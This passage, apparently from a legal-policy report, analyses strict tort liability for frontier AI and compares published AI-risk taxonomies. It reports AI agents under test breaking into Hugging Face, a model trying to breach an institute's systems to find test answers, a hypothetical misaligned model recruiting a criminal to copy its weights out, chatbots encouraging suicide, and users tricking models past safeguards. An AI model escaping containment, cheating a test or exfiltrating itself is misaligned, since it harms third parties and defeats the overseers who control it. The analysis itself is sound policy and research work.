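Porcaro wrote his essay in July 2026, as news was still emerging that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face and several other services. He builds on developers' statements that their models are rapidly getting better at exploiting security flaws and that safeguards against this are bound to be imperfect. If they are right, advanced AI creates a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove, just as someone using explosives cannot fully control where the debris lands.

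A court that accepted one of these arguments would also be choosing which harm is characteristic. Weil is mainly concerned with catastrophe, which supports counting the weapon, and also the break-in as a small instance of a model escaping control. That concern gives much less support for counting the suicide, even though his name for the activity covers it. Porcaro is concerned with damage to computer systems, which would include the break-in but not the weapon. Henson's reasoning, if a court extended it to frontier models, would support counting the wrong diagnosis.

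### Whether reasonable care is enough

All three arguments face the problem that, as Boston found, judges nearly always conclude that reasonable care would make an activity safe enough. Judge Richard Posner reasoned in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), which Henson quotes, that when people can avoid an activity's hazards by being careful, "there is no need to switch to strict liability".

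Henson's own example shows the difficulty. The researchers and the manufacturer tried a version of the tool that predicted health as well as cost, and the measured bias fell by 84%. Henson treats the remaining 16% as unavoidable risk, and adds that fixing one bias may create others that nobody has found. A judge could just as easily decide that the bias was a fault in the tool, since one careful change removed most of it.

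Porcaro's example has a similar weakness. He writes that OpenAI tested an advanced model "with few safeguards" and did not realise for nearly a week that it was responsible for the Hugging Face breach. Those facts would support a negligence claim, but they are weak evidence of the danger that would remain if a company tested the same model carefully. Another incident he mentions may support his argument better. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that specialises in testing models, reported that a model had tried to breach the institute's systems to find answers to an impossible test. But that was only an attempt, and a failed attempt may also be evidence that precautions work.

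In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that some failures come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent", so a court could not identify a precaution that the developer failed to take. This argument does not depend on any one incident. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite such a risk can itself be negligent. Pennsylvania's highest court held in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014) that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a stray cricket ball, Lord Reid said that if a ground is too dangerous for cricket, nobody should play there. Ramakrishnan also looked for AI developers that had defended themselves in court by calling their model's dangerous behavior impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. The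 developers that defended themselves in court all said they had taken reasonable precautions.

Ramakrishnan is right that negligence law can apply to a decision to release a model, but this doesn't make strict liability redundant. Under the Second Restatement's comments, which Henson quotes, carrying on an activity may itself be negligent if its value does not justify its risk. If the value does justify the risk, whoever carries on the activity does so "at his peril" and must pay for harm from the risk that remains despite care. Blasting is an example. Releasing a frontier model could be another, if the release was worth its risk and the company took care. Anyone the model then injured would have no negligence claim against that company.

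### Common usage

Under the Third Restatement, even a very dangerous activity is exempt if it is common. Weil argues that training frontier models is uncommon because few companies can afford it. Ramakrishnan expects that number to grow, citing Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's April 2026 prediction that open-source models from China would match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest model within a year and a half. If more developers have such models, it will be harder to call the activity uncommon.

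Shavell (2018) explains in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that an activity can also be common when only one company carries it on. The Third Restatement includes activities that are "pervasive within the community", so supplying electricity can count because the wires run everywhere. Courts have found operating a dam, irrigating crops, storing petroleum and putting on fireworks to be common. An AI company could compare its chatbot to the electricity supply, since both reach people in their homes and offices. The comparison works for release but works poorly for training and internal use, which take place inside a few companies and affect hardly anyone else until something escapes.

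Henson gives a different answer. The Third Restatement justifies the requirement partly by the public's acceptance of familiar risks, and people can't accept a risk they don't know about. Henson cites a Pew Research Center survey in which only 30% of Americans correctly identified all six everyday uses of AI they were asked about. The argument is good for software that a hospital runs without telling its patients, but less convincing for a chatbot, which people open on purpose.

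Shavell would abolish the requirement that an activity be uncommon. If one person's activity is dangerous enough to justify strict liability, and many others take it up, each of them is as dangerous as the first, yet all of them escape strict liability. Shavell found no other country that limits strict liability in this way. (The *Principles of European Tort Law* contain a similar condition, but they are not the law of any country.) He traces the requirement to the first Restatement of 1938 and concludes that its advisers devised it, since the earlier law did not contain it. He guesses that they wanted a convenient way to keep strict liability narrow.

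Under the common-usage requirement, the first developer of a dangerous kind of model could be strictly liable until its competitors caught up, and would then be exempt even though there would be more such models and more danger. Shavell's argument against the requirement is persuasive, and courts that follow the Second Restatement can already give common usage little weight. But without the requirement, the whole decision would depend on how much danger remains after reasonable care, and plaintiffs usually lose on that issue.

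### Sellers and users of dangerous things

Ramakrishnan's other doctrinal objection is that courts have generally refused to impose this kind of strict liability on those who sell or distribute dangerous things rather than use them. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), a suit against a gun manufacturer, Oregon's supreme court required a danger "inherent in the activity itself" and held that a danger arising from improper use was not enough. A comment in the Third Restatement makes the same point about selling guns.

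This objection is strong in examples (b) and (e), where somebody outside the company sets out to do harm. Weil distinguishes guns because nobody can make one that is suitable for home defense but useless for murder, whereas AI developers are working on safeguards against misuse. That difference may be a reason to expect more of AI developers than of gun makers. It also implies that care can reduce the danger, which is an argument for a negligence standard.

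In examples (c) and (d), the user and the patient use the models as the developer intended, one to chat and the other to ask about an illness. Because nobody misuses the models, the reasoning in *Burkett* fits these cases less well. But the developer is still a supplier in both, and a court that wanted to exempt suppliers from the doctrine could require the families to sue for negligence or products liability instead.

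The objection does not apply to example (a). The developer had sold nothing and had given no outsider access to the agents. It was running them for its own purposes, so it resembles the blaster more than the dynamite manufacturer. Under Ramakrishnan's own distinction, users of dangerous things can still be strictly liable, and elsewhere in the article he stresses that internal use can create serious risks before any commercial release. *Burkett* also involved people who misused the product, whereas the break-in involved no such person, unless a court treats the agents themselves as the wrongdoers.

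Whether the objection applies to "training" depends on when the harm happens. If an agent escaped during reinforcement learning, its developer would be in the same position as if it had escaped during a test. A harm that occurs a year after release also originates in training, but a plaintiff is unlikely to avoid the objection by calling the activity "training", because the objection applies to gun makers even though they make their guns before selling them.

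For the break-in, the developer would need other defenses. It could argue that the case is one for negligence because better containment would have prevented the escape. It could also argue that the doctrine focuses on physical harm, which Porcaro admits is a difficulty. He thinks courts could extend the doctrine, especially where a computer attack leads to physical harm, such as when agents disable equipment in an intensive care unit.

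### Benefits that the developer cannot collect

Ramakrishnan's main objection is about policy and would apply to legislatures as well as courts. Under strict liability, a company pays for all the harm it causes but may earn only part of the value it creates, so it will do too little of some useful things. For example, a developer might have to decide how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Most people who ask will benefit, but if the developer must pay whenever someone uses the answer for self-harm, it has a reason to make the model refuse far too often. Under negligence, it pays only if providing the information was unjustified. The choice of rule could also affect which customers a company serves, since chatbots for the general public will reach more people with mental illness than tools for businesses.

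Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, answers that governments should pay for the benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes. Excusing a company from paying for harm is also a subsidy, and a poorly targeted one, because it rewards dangerous AI along with useful AI. Shavell takes the same view of dangerous activities in general, calling strict liability combined with subsidies "the right response in principle" (quoted in Ramakrishnan).

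Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the decision about medicine doses, because each refusal would still save the developer from a possible lawsuit, however much money it received. The government would have to subsidise particular answers in particular circumstances, and he thinks no legislature is likely to create such a scheme or be able to run it well.

His argument is stronger when a model is answering questions from the public, but internal use is different. A developer that has to pay for escapes will contain its agents more securely or run fewer dangerous tests, and neither change denies anyone an answer. Some valuable research may slow down, but governments have long funded research through grants, so Weil's remedy is practical for internal use.

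A court could weigh these benefits itself under the Second Restatement's test, but not under the Third's.

### Companies that cannot pay

Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability gives companies worse incentives when the damage could exceed everything they own. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets chooses among three safety programs and might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The last two columns of the table, calculated from his figures, add the cost of each program to the average loss, first for the developer, which can lose only its $5 billion, and then for society as a whole.

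| Safety program | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total for the developer | Total for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the developer would choose the basic program, which is the cheapest for it and the worst of the three for society. Negligence can improve on this, because a careful company pays no damages. If courts accepted the advanced program as reasonable care, that program's total cost to the developer would fall to $50 million, and the developer would choose it over the basic one. But if courts required the comprehensive program, meeting that standard would cost $200 million, while the basic program and the risk of bankruptcy would still cost only $60 million. A developer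 that cared only about money would then choose the basic program. On Ramakrishnan's figures, negligence therefore gets the developer to the middle program at best. Weil's proposal for punitive damages in smaller cases is meant to address the same problem under strict liability.

### Courts and legislatures

Weil has written that treating any software project as abnormally dangerous would be a "substantial doctrinal innovation", and that strict liability is "not the likely outcome of a mechanical application of existing doctrine". But he objected when a commentator reported him as accepting that frontier AI was "super unlikely" to fit the legal definition. He believes that courts should extend the doctrine if the evidence persuades them that advanced AI poses a significant risk of human extinction, and that doing so would be consistent with its purpose. Porcaro concedes that the argument "isn't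 a slam-dunk", but wrote in late July 2026 that it was "a matter of time" before someone tried it in court.

A legislature would have more freedom than a court. Ramakrishnan accepts that it could impose strict liability for certain AI capabilities regardless of the case law on sellers and common usage, although he thinks it should not. Weil prefers legislation because courts can only decide cases as they arise, so a developer might learn that it is strictly liable years after it trained the model. With a statute, the developer could know in advance, while it can still decide to train the model differently or not at all.

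## Naming the hazards: the main taxonomies of AI risk compared

Once a court or legislature has named the activity, it has to say which hazards make that activity abnormally dangerous. It can draw on dozens of published taxonomies, organised lists of what can go wrong with AI. These were written to brief governments, plan safety research or choose what to test, not to decide lawsuits, and they divide the same harms differently depending on their purpose.

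### Sorting by who means harm

The nearest thing to an official list is the *International AI Safety Report*, in which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) summarise the science for policymakers. More than 100 experts guided the work, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The writers divide the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories:

- malicious use, such as fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons;
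- malfunctions, which include both unreliable answers and loss of control over an AI system;
- systemic risks, such as effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions.

The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The writers narrowed the scope partly to complement the work of a United Nations panel, so the omission of these harms does not show that experts consider them uncharacteristic of capable models.

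The malfunctions category is a bigger problem for a court because it groups the escaped agents in example (a) with the wrong diagnosis in example (d). A judge may well want to apply strict liability to one and negligence to the other.

Researchers at Google DeepMind separate the two. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, group risks by the safeguards that might stop them. A company needs different defenses against a hostile user and a hostile model, so the researchers ask which of them, if either, has bad intent. They arrive at four areas:

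- misuse, where a user instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes;
- misalignment, where the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend;
- mistakes, where the system causes harm without knowing that it will, like an agent that burns out a power line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance;
- structural risks, which arise from the interaction of many people, organisations or systems, so that changing one person's behavior or one system's safety controls would not have prevented the harm.

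The boundary between misalignment and mistakes depends on what the model knew, and the researchers use "know" very broadly. The word covers both a bias that a model has picked up as a kind of instinct and a sincere belief, learned in training, that some harmful action is good. Many failures that look like mistakes could therefore count as misalignment. For example, the same wrong diagnosis is a mistake if the model never learned about the disease, but arguably misalignment if the model had the right answer and gave a more agreeable one because human raters had rewarded agreeable answers.

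Other schemes show no expert consensus on whether ordinary accidents are a distinctive hazard of AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of an online textbook on AI safety, sorts risks by who or what bears the main responsibility: people (misuse), AI systems (misalignment), or the interaction of AI with society (systemic risks). It counts accidents among the "risk amplifiers" that make every other risk worse, alongside competitive pressure and corporate indifference, rather than giving them their own category. A 2025 framework from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, summarised in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), instead lists accidents as a main type of risk beside misuse, loss of control and systemic risks.

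### Sorting by cause, timing and kind of harm

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, collected other people's lists and looked for a common structure. Their database, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) hosts, held about 770 risks from 43 frameworks when it opened in August 2024. The latest published count is 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. The team describes the cause of each risk on three axes:

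| Axis | Possible values | Share of risks |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | An AI system's decision or action; a human's; other | AI 42%, human 38% |
| Intent | An expected outcome of pursuing a goal; an unexpected one; other | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35% |
| Timing | Before deployment; after deployment; both or unclear | Before 13%, after 62%, both or unclear 25% |

These percentages reflect what authors have written about, not how often anything happens. The database can include the same hazard many times if it appears in many frameworks, and it omits any hazard that nobody has thought of.

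The 13% matters if a legislature decides to regulate internal use, because less has been written about the hazards of that phase. Slattery and colleagues warn that too much attention to deployed systems may "blind us to threats from development itself". They also admit that the timing axis simplifies how companies work, since developers release, monitor and retrain models in repeated cycles. A model that a company's engineers have used for months but no customer has seen could reasonably count as either pre-deployment or post-deployment.

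A second MIT scheme sorts risks by kind of hazard or harm into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* describes three subdomains that come close to the distinctions a court would want. One covers AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human goals. Another covers AI with dangerous capabilities, such as skill in deception or weapons development. The third covers AI that fails at its task because it lacks capability or robustness.

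Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, distinguishes capability, where a model succeeds at something people don't want, from failure, where it fails at something they do want. One of Chin's six other dimensions, reach, separates harm to those involved in an activity from harm to third parties, which resembles tort law's concern for people living near someone who uses explosives. But Chin classifies chemical, biological and nuclear risks as "internalized", even though the victims of an attack usually have nothing to do with the model or its user, and a court would treat them as third parties. So a taxonomy may use a distinction that lawyers would recognise but apply it differently.

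The newest of these schemes comes from *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026 by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. It sorts risks by their impact into five areas: misuse and crime, the integrity of information, critical systems, effects on society and thinking, and catastrophic or existential risks. The first four areas are defined by subject and the last mainly by the size of the harm, so a biological attack could belong under crime or catastrophe, depending on how many people it killed.

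### Two earlier schemes

Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's 2023 taxonomy sorts large-scale harms by accountability, but it may be less useful to lawyers than that suggests, because some of its types depend on the developer's state of mind. Chin lists six types: diffusion of responsibility, effects "bigger than expected", effects "worse than expected", willful indifference, criminal weaponization and state weaponization. If the developer in example (a) had no idea that its agents could get out, the effects were bigger or worse than expected, but if it knew and carried on, the same break-in would be willful indifference. Strict liability exists so that a victim does not have to prove what the developer knew.

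Also in 2023, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues named four sources of catastrophe: malicious use, an AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. A race between companies might lead someone to skip a safety test, and a badly run organisation might not notice. Either could lead to a rogue AI, so the same disaster can have three of the four sources. The list suits someone who wants to prevent disasters and needs to know every point at which to intervene. It is less helpful under section 519(2), which concerns the kind of harm and not the commercial pressure behind it.

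### How developers choose which risks to track

Companies that build frontier models have to decide which risks justify special tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria, and the company tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets all of them:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from frontier AI to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests can closely follow the capability that creates the danger.
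- Severe: the harm could mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- Net new: without frontier AI, existing tools (for example, those available in 2021) could not bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or in the hands of that attacker.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because nobody has a feasible remedy.

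OpenAI tracks three areas under these criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). The criteria date from version 2 of the framework, issued in April 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) wrote that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August the company applied the framework to a forthcoming model, Astra. OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the highest level of cyber capability.

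A judge who applied the five criteria would get odd results. The Dyers' cracked basement would fall far short of the severity criterion, yet it is exactly the kind of harm that makes blasting abnormally dangerous. Requiring harm to be irremediable also fits tort law poorly, since its main remedy is money for damage that somebody can repair or at least value.

Measurability is the most awkward criterion. Careful testing will not reveal a dangerous capability that nobody can measure, which makes such a capability a good candidate for strict liability. OpenAI has put some of the hazards closest to example (a) on a lower list of "research categories" that do not meet all five criteria. They include a model's ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, and its ability to copy itself and resist shutdown. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness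 Framework 2.0*, objects that the framework covers only specific, named and measurable threats. Measurability is a sensible condition for a company deciding where to spend its testing budget, but as a condition of liability it would make victims lose their cases because the danger was too poorly understood.

OpenAI uses a different list in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to explain how it meets Californian and European rules. The framework also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is a tracked category in its own right. A chatbot that encourages a user's suicide, as in example (c), is closer to manipulation than to any of the three areas OpenAI tracks.

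### The six examples under six schemes

None of these authors classified the six examples, so the classifications in the table are this report's own, based on their definitions. Critch and Russell, Hendrycks and colleagues, and OpenAI were concerned with harm on a very large scale. Most of the examples are too small for those lists, but the table classifies them by type regardless of scale.

| Example | Bengio and colleagues | Shah and colleagues | Slattery and colleagues | Critch and Russell | Hendrycks and colleagues | OpenAI |
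|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Break-in by agents under test | Malfunction | Misalignment or mistake | AI, intentional, before deployment | Bigger or worse than expected, or willful indifference | Rogue AI or organizational risk | Tracked: cybersecurity |
| (b) Help with a biological weapon | Malicious use | Misuse | Human, intentional, after deployment | Criminal weaponization | Malicious use | Tracked: biological |
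| (c) Suicide after encouragement | Malfunction or systemic risk | Misalignment or mistake | AI or other, unintentional, after deployment | Worse than expected, or willful indifference | No clear place | Not tracked |
| (d) Wrong diagnosis | Malfunction | Usually mistake | AI, unintentional, after deployment | Worse than expected | No clear place | Not tracked |
| (e) Fraudulent e-mail | Malicious use | Misuse | Human, intentional, after deployment | Criminal weaponization | Malicious use | Not tracked |
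| (f) Lorry accident | None | None | Human, unintentional, before deployment | None | None | Not tracked |

The schemes are most alike in how they classify the weapon and the e-mail, because in both cases a person sets out to do harm. OpenAI tracks only the weapon because its potential harm is more severe. The "net new" criterion would separate the two less clearly, because it explicitly includes scale and cost. Swindlers sent bulk e-mail long before 2021, but a model may let one person send convincing, individually written messages at a scale or cost that was previously impossible.

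Under MIT's definitions, the classification of the break-in depends on whose action one considers. The agents broke into another company's computers in pursuit of a goal, so by their action, an AI caused the harm intentionally. But the developer chose to run the test and did not expect a break-in, so by that decision, a human caused the harm unintentionally. Shah and colleagues would ask instead whether the agents knew that their developer did not want the break-in. OpenAI's category depends on the agents' skill, not their motives, and would be the same if a human hacker had directed them.

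The taxonomies differ most on how to classify the suicide. Under Bengio and colleagues' categories, it could be a malfunction, if the chatbot failed to respond properly to a person in crisis, or part of a systemic problem, if the cause was the user's growing dependence on chatbots. MIT's scheme would label the cause "AI" on the first account and "other" on the second, since "other" includes harm arising from interaction between a person and an AI system. Its domains would likewise place the case under either exposure to harmful content or overreliance. For Shah and colleagues, the classification again depends on what the model knew, and for Critch and Russell it depends on what the company knew. Hendrycks and colleagues' four sources of risk do not obviously include a chatbot that simply handled a conversation badly.

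The taxonomies disagree mostly about whether to include the diagnostic error at all. Those that cover everyday harm classify it as a failure to perform well. OpenAI's list excludes it because the harm is too small.

The lorry accident in example (f) should be easy to exclude, but MIT's three axes can describe it. A human caused it, unintentionally, before deployment. It also meets Slattery and colleagues' definition of AI risk, which includes any possible misfortune connected with developing or deploying AI, because delivering servers for a training run is connected with development. None of the 24 subdomains fits a road accident, so a sensible user of the database would leave it out. But a legislature that defined covered harms only by entity, intent and timing could not exclude it.

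### Four meanings of "distinctive"

These lists are based on the idea that some harms are distinctive of capable AI and others are not. Authors use at least four different ideas of what makes a harm distinctive, often without separating them.

One test is whether a harm is new in kind. OpenAI uses this test for its "Critical" level, which requires a "qualitatively new threat vector" with no ready precedent. The law does not require novelty. American courts began to apply strict liability to blasting after people had used explosives for centuries. The common-usage condition in the Third Restatement concerns how unusual the activity is, not whether the harm is new. Novelty also depends on how broadly the harm is described. An AI agent that decides to leave its test environment may be new, but computer worms have spread further than their makers intended since the 1980s.

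A harm may be larger in scale than before. OpenAI's lower "High" level covers capabilities that significantly increase existing risks, such as a model that helps novices make known biological weapons. Under both Restatements, scale helps decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous. But once an activity qualifies, a small harm of the right kind is enough, so the Dyers did not have to show that the blasting had damaged the whole neighbourhood.

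A harm may depend on capability, becoming more likely as models improve. Bengio and colleagues mean roughly this by risks at the frontier. Legally, something like this is needed because the harm has to come from what makes the activity special. We can check for this by imagining a weaker model, just as we can imagine milk in place of the gasoline in *Siegler*. A much weaker model probably could not have broken into another company's computers in example (a), and it would have been less useful to the novice in example (b).

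The wrong diagnosis is different because better models make fewer errors, which a developer could use as a defense. But a plaintiff could reply that the model's capability led people to rely on it, even though the error itself came from a lack of capability. Few patients would ask a weak model for a diagnosis, and people have reason to stop checking a model that is right nearly every time. The suicide is similar, because an old-fashioned chatbot could produce a harmful sentence but could hardly have kept a user talking for months.

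The last condition is that care cannot remove the harm. Courts rely on this condition most, as Boston's review of the cases showed, but none of the taxonomies uses it to divide its categories. Shah and colleagues come closest because they group risks by safeguard. They write that when there is no adversary, ordinary safety engineering such as testing "can drastically reduce risks", so they leave mistakes out of their research plan. A developer sued over the wrong diagnosis would cite this in its defence.

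The developer's argument would be good but incomplete. Shah and colleagues were writing about harm severe enough to affect humanity significantly, and precautions that reliably prevent a catastrophe may still allow a steady number of individual deaths. They also propose extensive safeguards against misuse and misalignment, including access controls, monitoring and training methods, which a developer could cite as evidence that care works against those risks too. But the researchers call their approach exploratory and expect it to change, which is some evidence that reasonable care does not yet remove the danger.

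Under the legal test, the harm must come from what the model can do, and a significant risk of it must remain when developers take reasonable care. Without the first condition, the lorry accident would pass, because careful drivers still hit pedestrians, and without the second, so would a hazard that grows with capability but might be easy to control. On that reading, the break-in is the strongest of the six examples, unless its developer can show that better containment would have stopped it. The weapon clearly depends on capability, but the effectiveness of safeguards is disputed. The fraudulent e-mail is mainly a matter of scale, and the diagnosis fits neither condition well.

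### Overlapping categories

Most authors acknowledge that their categories overlap. Shah and colleagues call their four areas "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". Grey and Segerie write that the risks are "not cleanly separable" and that most of them arise from a combination of factors. MIT's seven domains also overlap. Each risk gets only one value on each of MIT's three causal axes, but the team coded the entity as "other" for 21% of the coded risks because the cause was ambiguous or lay in the interaction between people and AI.

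Overlap between categories does little harm in a survey. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it copy its own weights out of the company. For such mixed cases, they advise including safeguards against both misalignment and misuse. This costs the company some extra money but makes it safer, and a researcher who counts the scenario twice introduces only a small error into a table.

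Suppose the plan succeeds and the copied model damages a hospital's computers. The hospital would call this misconduct by a model its developer was running internally. The developer would call it theft by a criminal and cite the Washington decision on stolen explosives. Each side could find an expert and a respectable taxonomy to support its label. If strict liability covers misalignment but not misuse, whether the hospital has to prove negligence may depend on the label, and the parties would spend heavily on arguing over it. A judge cannot choose both labels or leave the case under "other". If the plaintiff must prove that the harm falls within a risk that strict liability covers, every case that is too hard to classify will be decided under negligence.

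Overlap between the two categories matters only where liability depends on which one applies. In the Alaskan storage magazine case, the event was both a crime and an explosion of stored explosives. The court did not have to choose between them, because the explosion was enough for liability. A court could likewise define an AI risk by the dangerous capability, regardless of who or what set it in motion. MIT's subdomain for dangerous capabilities already does this, covering mass harm due to malicious people, misaligned systems or system failure. This approach would spare the court many arguments about what a model knew, but it would also make developers strictly liable for some deliberate acts by their customers. Courts have generally refused to impose such liability on gun makers.

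### How consistently people classify incidents

A distinction between categories is usable only if different people classify the same incident the same way. Researchers often measure this agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. The formula is κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where Pₒ is the share of cases on which two raters agreed and Pₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree by chance.

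Suppose two claims handlers at an insurer read the same 100 incident reports and mark each one "characteristic" or "ordinary". Each marks 20 as characteristic and 80 as ordinary, and they agree on 80 of the 100. Two people who assigned labels at random in those proportions would both say "ordinary" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both say "characteristic" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree 68% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean no better than chance. The score is low because the handlers agreed on only 10 of the 30 incidents that at least one of them marked as characteristic.

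*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports the highest agreement between raters in the recent literature on AI incidents, but its test was also the smallest. The author and an engineer at Meta separately sorted 20 incidents into a six-class taxonomy of failures in AI systems and agreed on all 20, which gives a kappa of 1.00. The engineer had not seen the author's labels but had written a work that the paper cites, as the author disclosed. Twenty incidents are also too few to support much confidence, because two raters who disagree about one case in ten would still agree on all 20 about 12% of the time.

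The hard cases in that test are more informative than the score. In some incidents, a model invented legal advice or citations, which led to legal liability. The taxonomy had one class for making things up and another for legal liability, and both raters chose liability. Lawyers applying the harm-within-the-risk limit would face the same choice, but opposing sides would have a financial reason to disagree. If a model's invented facts lead to a patient's death, one side will want to classify the case by the invention and the other by the death.

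Larger exercises have produced lower agreement between people. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) used 32 subcategories and allowed several for each record. Two human annotators reached a kappa of 0.76, which counts as substantial on the usual scale. A language model reached 0.84 with one annotator and 0.88 with the other, so it agreed with each of them more than they agreed with each other. This suggests that a model could do routine sorting about as consistently as a person, though it doesn't prove that the model was right. However, the subcategories described how companies and governments responded to incidents, not what caused them.

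Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, gave raters a task closer to an insurer's. They had to decide whether an incident matched a precisely worded question that specified who was at risk, what exposed them, what counted as harm and over what period. Kappa was 0.56 and 0.68 between pairs of people, and 0.69 and 0.81 between a model and people. There were only a few pairs of raters, so these figures could easily change in a larger study, but the human scores are low for a task with such detailed instructions.

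Their work also shows that it can be hard to define a single incident. One question concerned conversations in which American users sought support about suicide or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage it. The model found 12 matching database entries for 2025. Six described individual people, three described safety tests, and three were broader accounts, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about its users. The model estimated that the 12 entries together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. A policy that pays per incident would need a rule for counting incidents before anyone could classify them.

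*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) used a language model to classify each incident three times and kept any category that appeared at least twice. This was the only check on the classifications, and it filters out random variation but not consistent errors, such as a misunderstanding of "misuse". Slattery and colleagues say that they have not formally tested whether outside users can apply the MIT taxonomies reliably. At an earlier stage, two authors chose which papers to include and agreed on 21 of 23, but this doesn't show whether people would classify the risks in those papers the same way.

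None of these studies tested the distinction that strict liability would depend on most, between harm that a person brings about, harm that a model pursues and plain error. A useful test would give judges, engineers and claims handlers the same few hundred incidents and ask each of them to sort the incidents into these three categories. It would need plenty of mixed cases, since a sample of obvious frauds and blunders would produce a high kappa even if raters disagreed on the harder ones. It should also give some raters only a news story and others the developer's internal records. News stories rarely reveal what information the model had, so two raters who agree after reading one might both change their minds after reading the logs.

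## Sorting harms that people cause with a model's help

In examples (b) and (e), the harm comes through a person who intends it, the novice who wants a biological weapon or the swindler who wants other people's money. A judge would have to decide whether the wrongdoer's choice takes the harm out of the developer's risk, and how much the model added to what the wrongdoer could have done anyway. Wright, in *The Grounds and Extent of Legal Responsibility*, treats these as two separate limits on responsibility, both distinct from the harm-within-the-risk limit. The first covers superseding causes, which are later events, often crimes, that relieve an earlier actor of liability. The second, the "no-worse-off" limit, covers harm that the victim would have suffered anyway.

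### Intervening wrongdoers

Under section 522 of the Second Restatement, as vLex's *Section 16.26 Restatement (Second) of Torts § 522* (2016) summarises it, whoever carries on an abnormally dangerous activity stays strictly liable even if an animal, a force of nature or another person's innocent, negligent or reckless conduct caused the harm. If a careless driver rams a truck full of explosives, the haulier is still liable for the explosion. But the drafters declined to say whether this holds when the other person causes the harm intentionally. The novice and the swindler both act intentionally, so section 522 does not settle either example.

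Whether a harm counts as characteristic matters when somebody misuses a model carelessly. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that gives a university a copy of its newest model. The university fine-tunes the model badly to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient is misdiagnosed. He finds it hard to believe that any court would hold the developer liable unless the developer had reason to expect carelessness. Under section 522, however, the university's negligence would be no defence if supplying the model were abnormally dangerous and wrong diagnoses were part of the danger. A court that shared his view would have to rule that wrong diagnoses are not part of the danger.

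Courts have had to deal with intentional crimes case by case, and in two cases involving stolen explosives the result did not depend simply on whether someone had committed a crime. The Supreme Court of Alaska held the storage companies strictly liable after thieves blew up their explosives. LexPlug's *Yukon Equipment, Inc. v. Fireman's Fund Insurance Co*, a summary of the case, gives the rule that a crime relieves the company of liability only if it is highly extraordinary. This one was not, since intruders had broken into the magazine at least six times before. The Court of Appeals of Washington rejected strict liability for the dormitory explosion, which killed a young man and seriously injured two campus police officers. It based its decision on the kind of harm, not on the theft.

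Misuse of AI models is not extraordinary either. Ramakrishnan notes that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 finding vulnerabilities in the safeguards of every system it had tested. A user who tricks a hosted model into helping with a weapon resembles the Alaskan thieves, because the dangerous work happens on the developer's own computers. Someone who downloads an open model and strips out its safeguards is more like the man who took explosives from the quarry. If courts followed that comparison, developers would have more protection when they published a model's weights than when they kept control of them, even though open release makes misuse harder to stop.

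The comparison is poor because a thief stole the quarry's explosives, while an open developer publishes its model on purpose. A court should treat publication as the developer's own act and apply the Washington result only to stolen models.

Section 19 of the Third Restatement covers a related problem in negligence law, where someone's conduct gives other people an opportunity to misbehave. In comment h, which Ramakrishnan quotes, the drafters advise caution when the conduct is "ordinary and normal", such as putting up a roadside display that may distract drivers, or selling cars or guns that some buyers will misuse. The drafters thought it would be "troublesome" to send every claim about such conduct to a jury, so they wanted judges to decide first whether the seller owed the victim any duty. Courts have held, for instance, that car dealers need not check whether their customers have valid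 licences.

Strict liability for selling ordinary goods would be hard to justify if the seller often has a defence even to a negligence claim. A model that can help someone design a pathogen is not an ordinary product in the way an e-mail tool is, so the comment gives the model's developer much less support.

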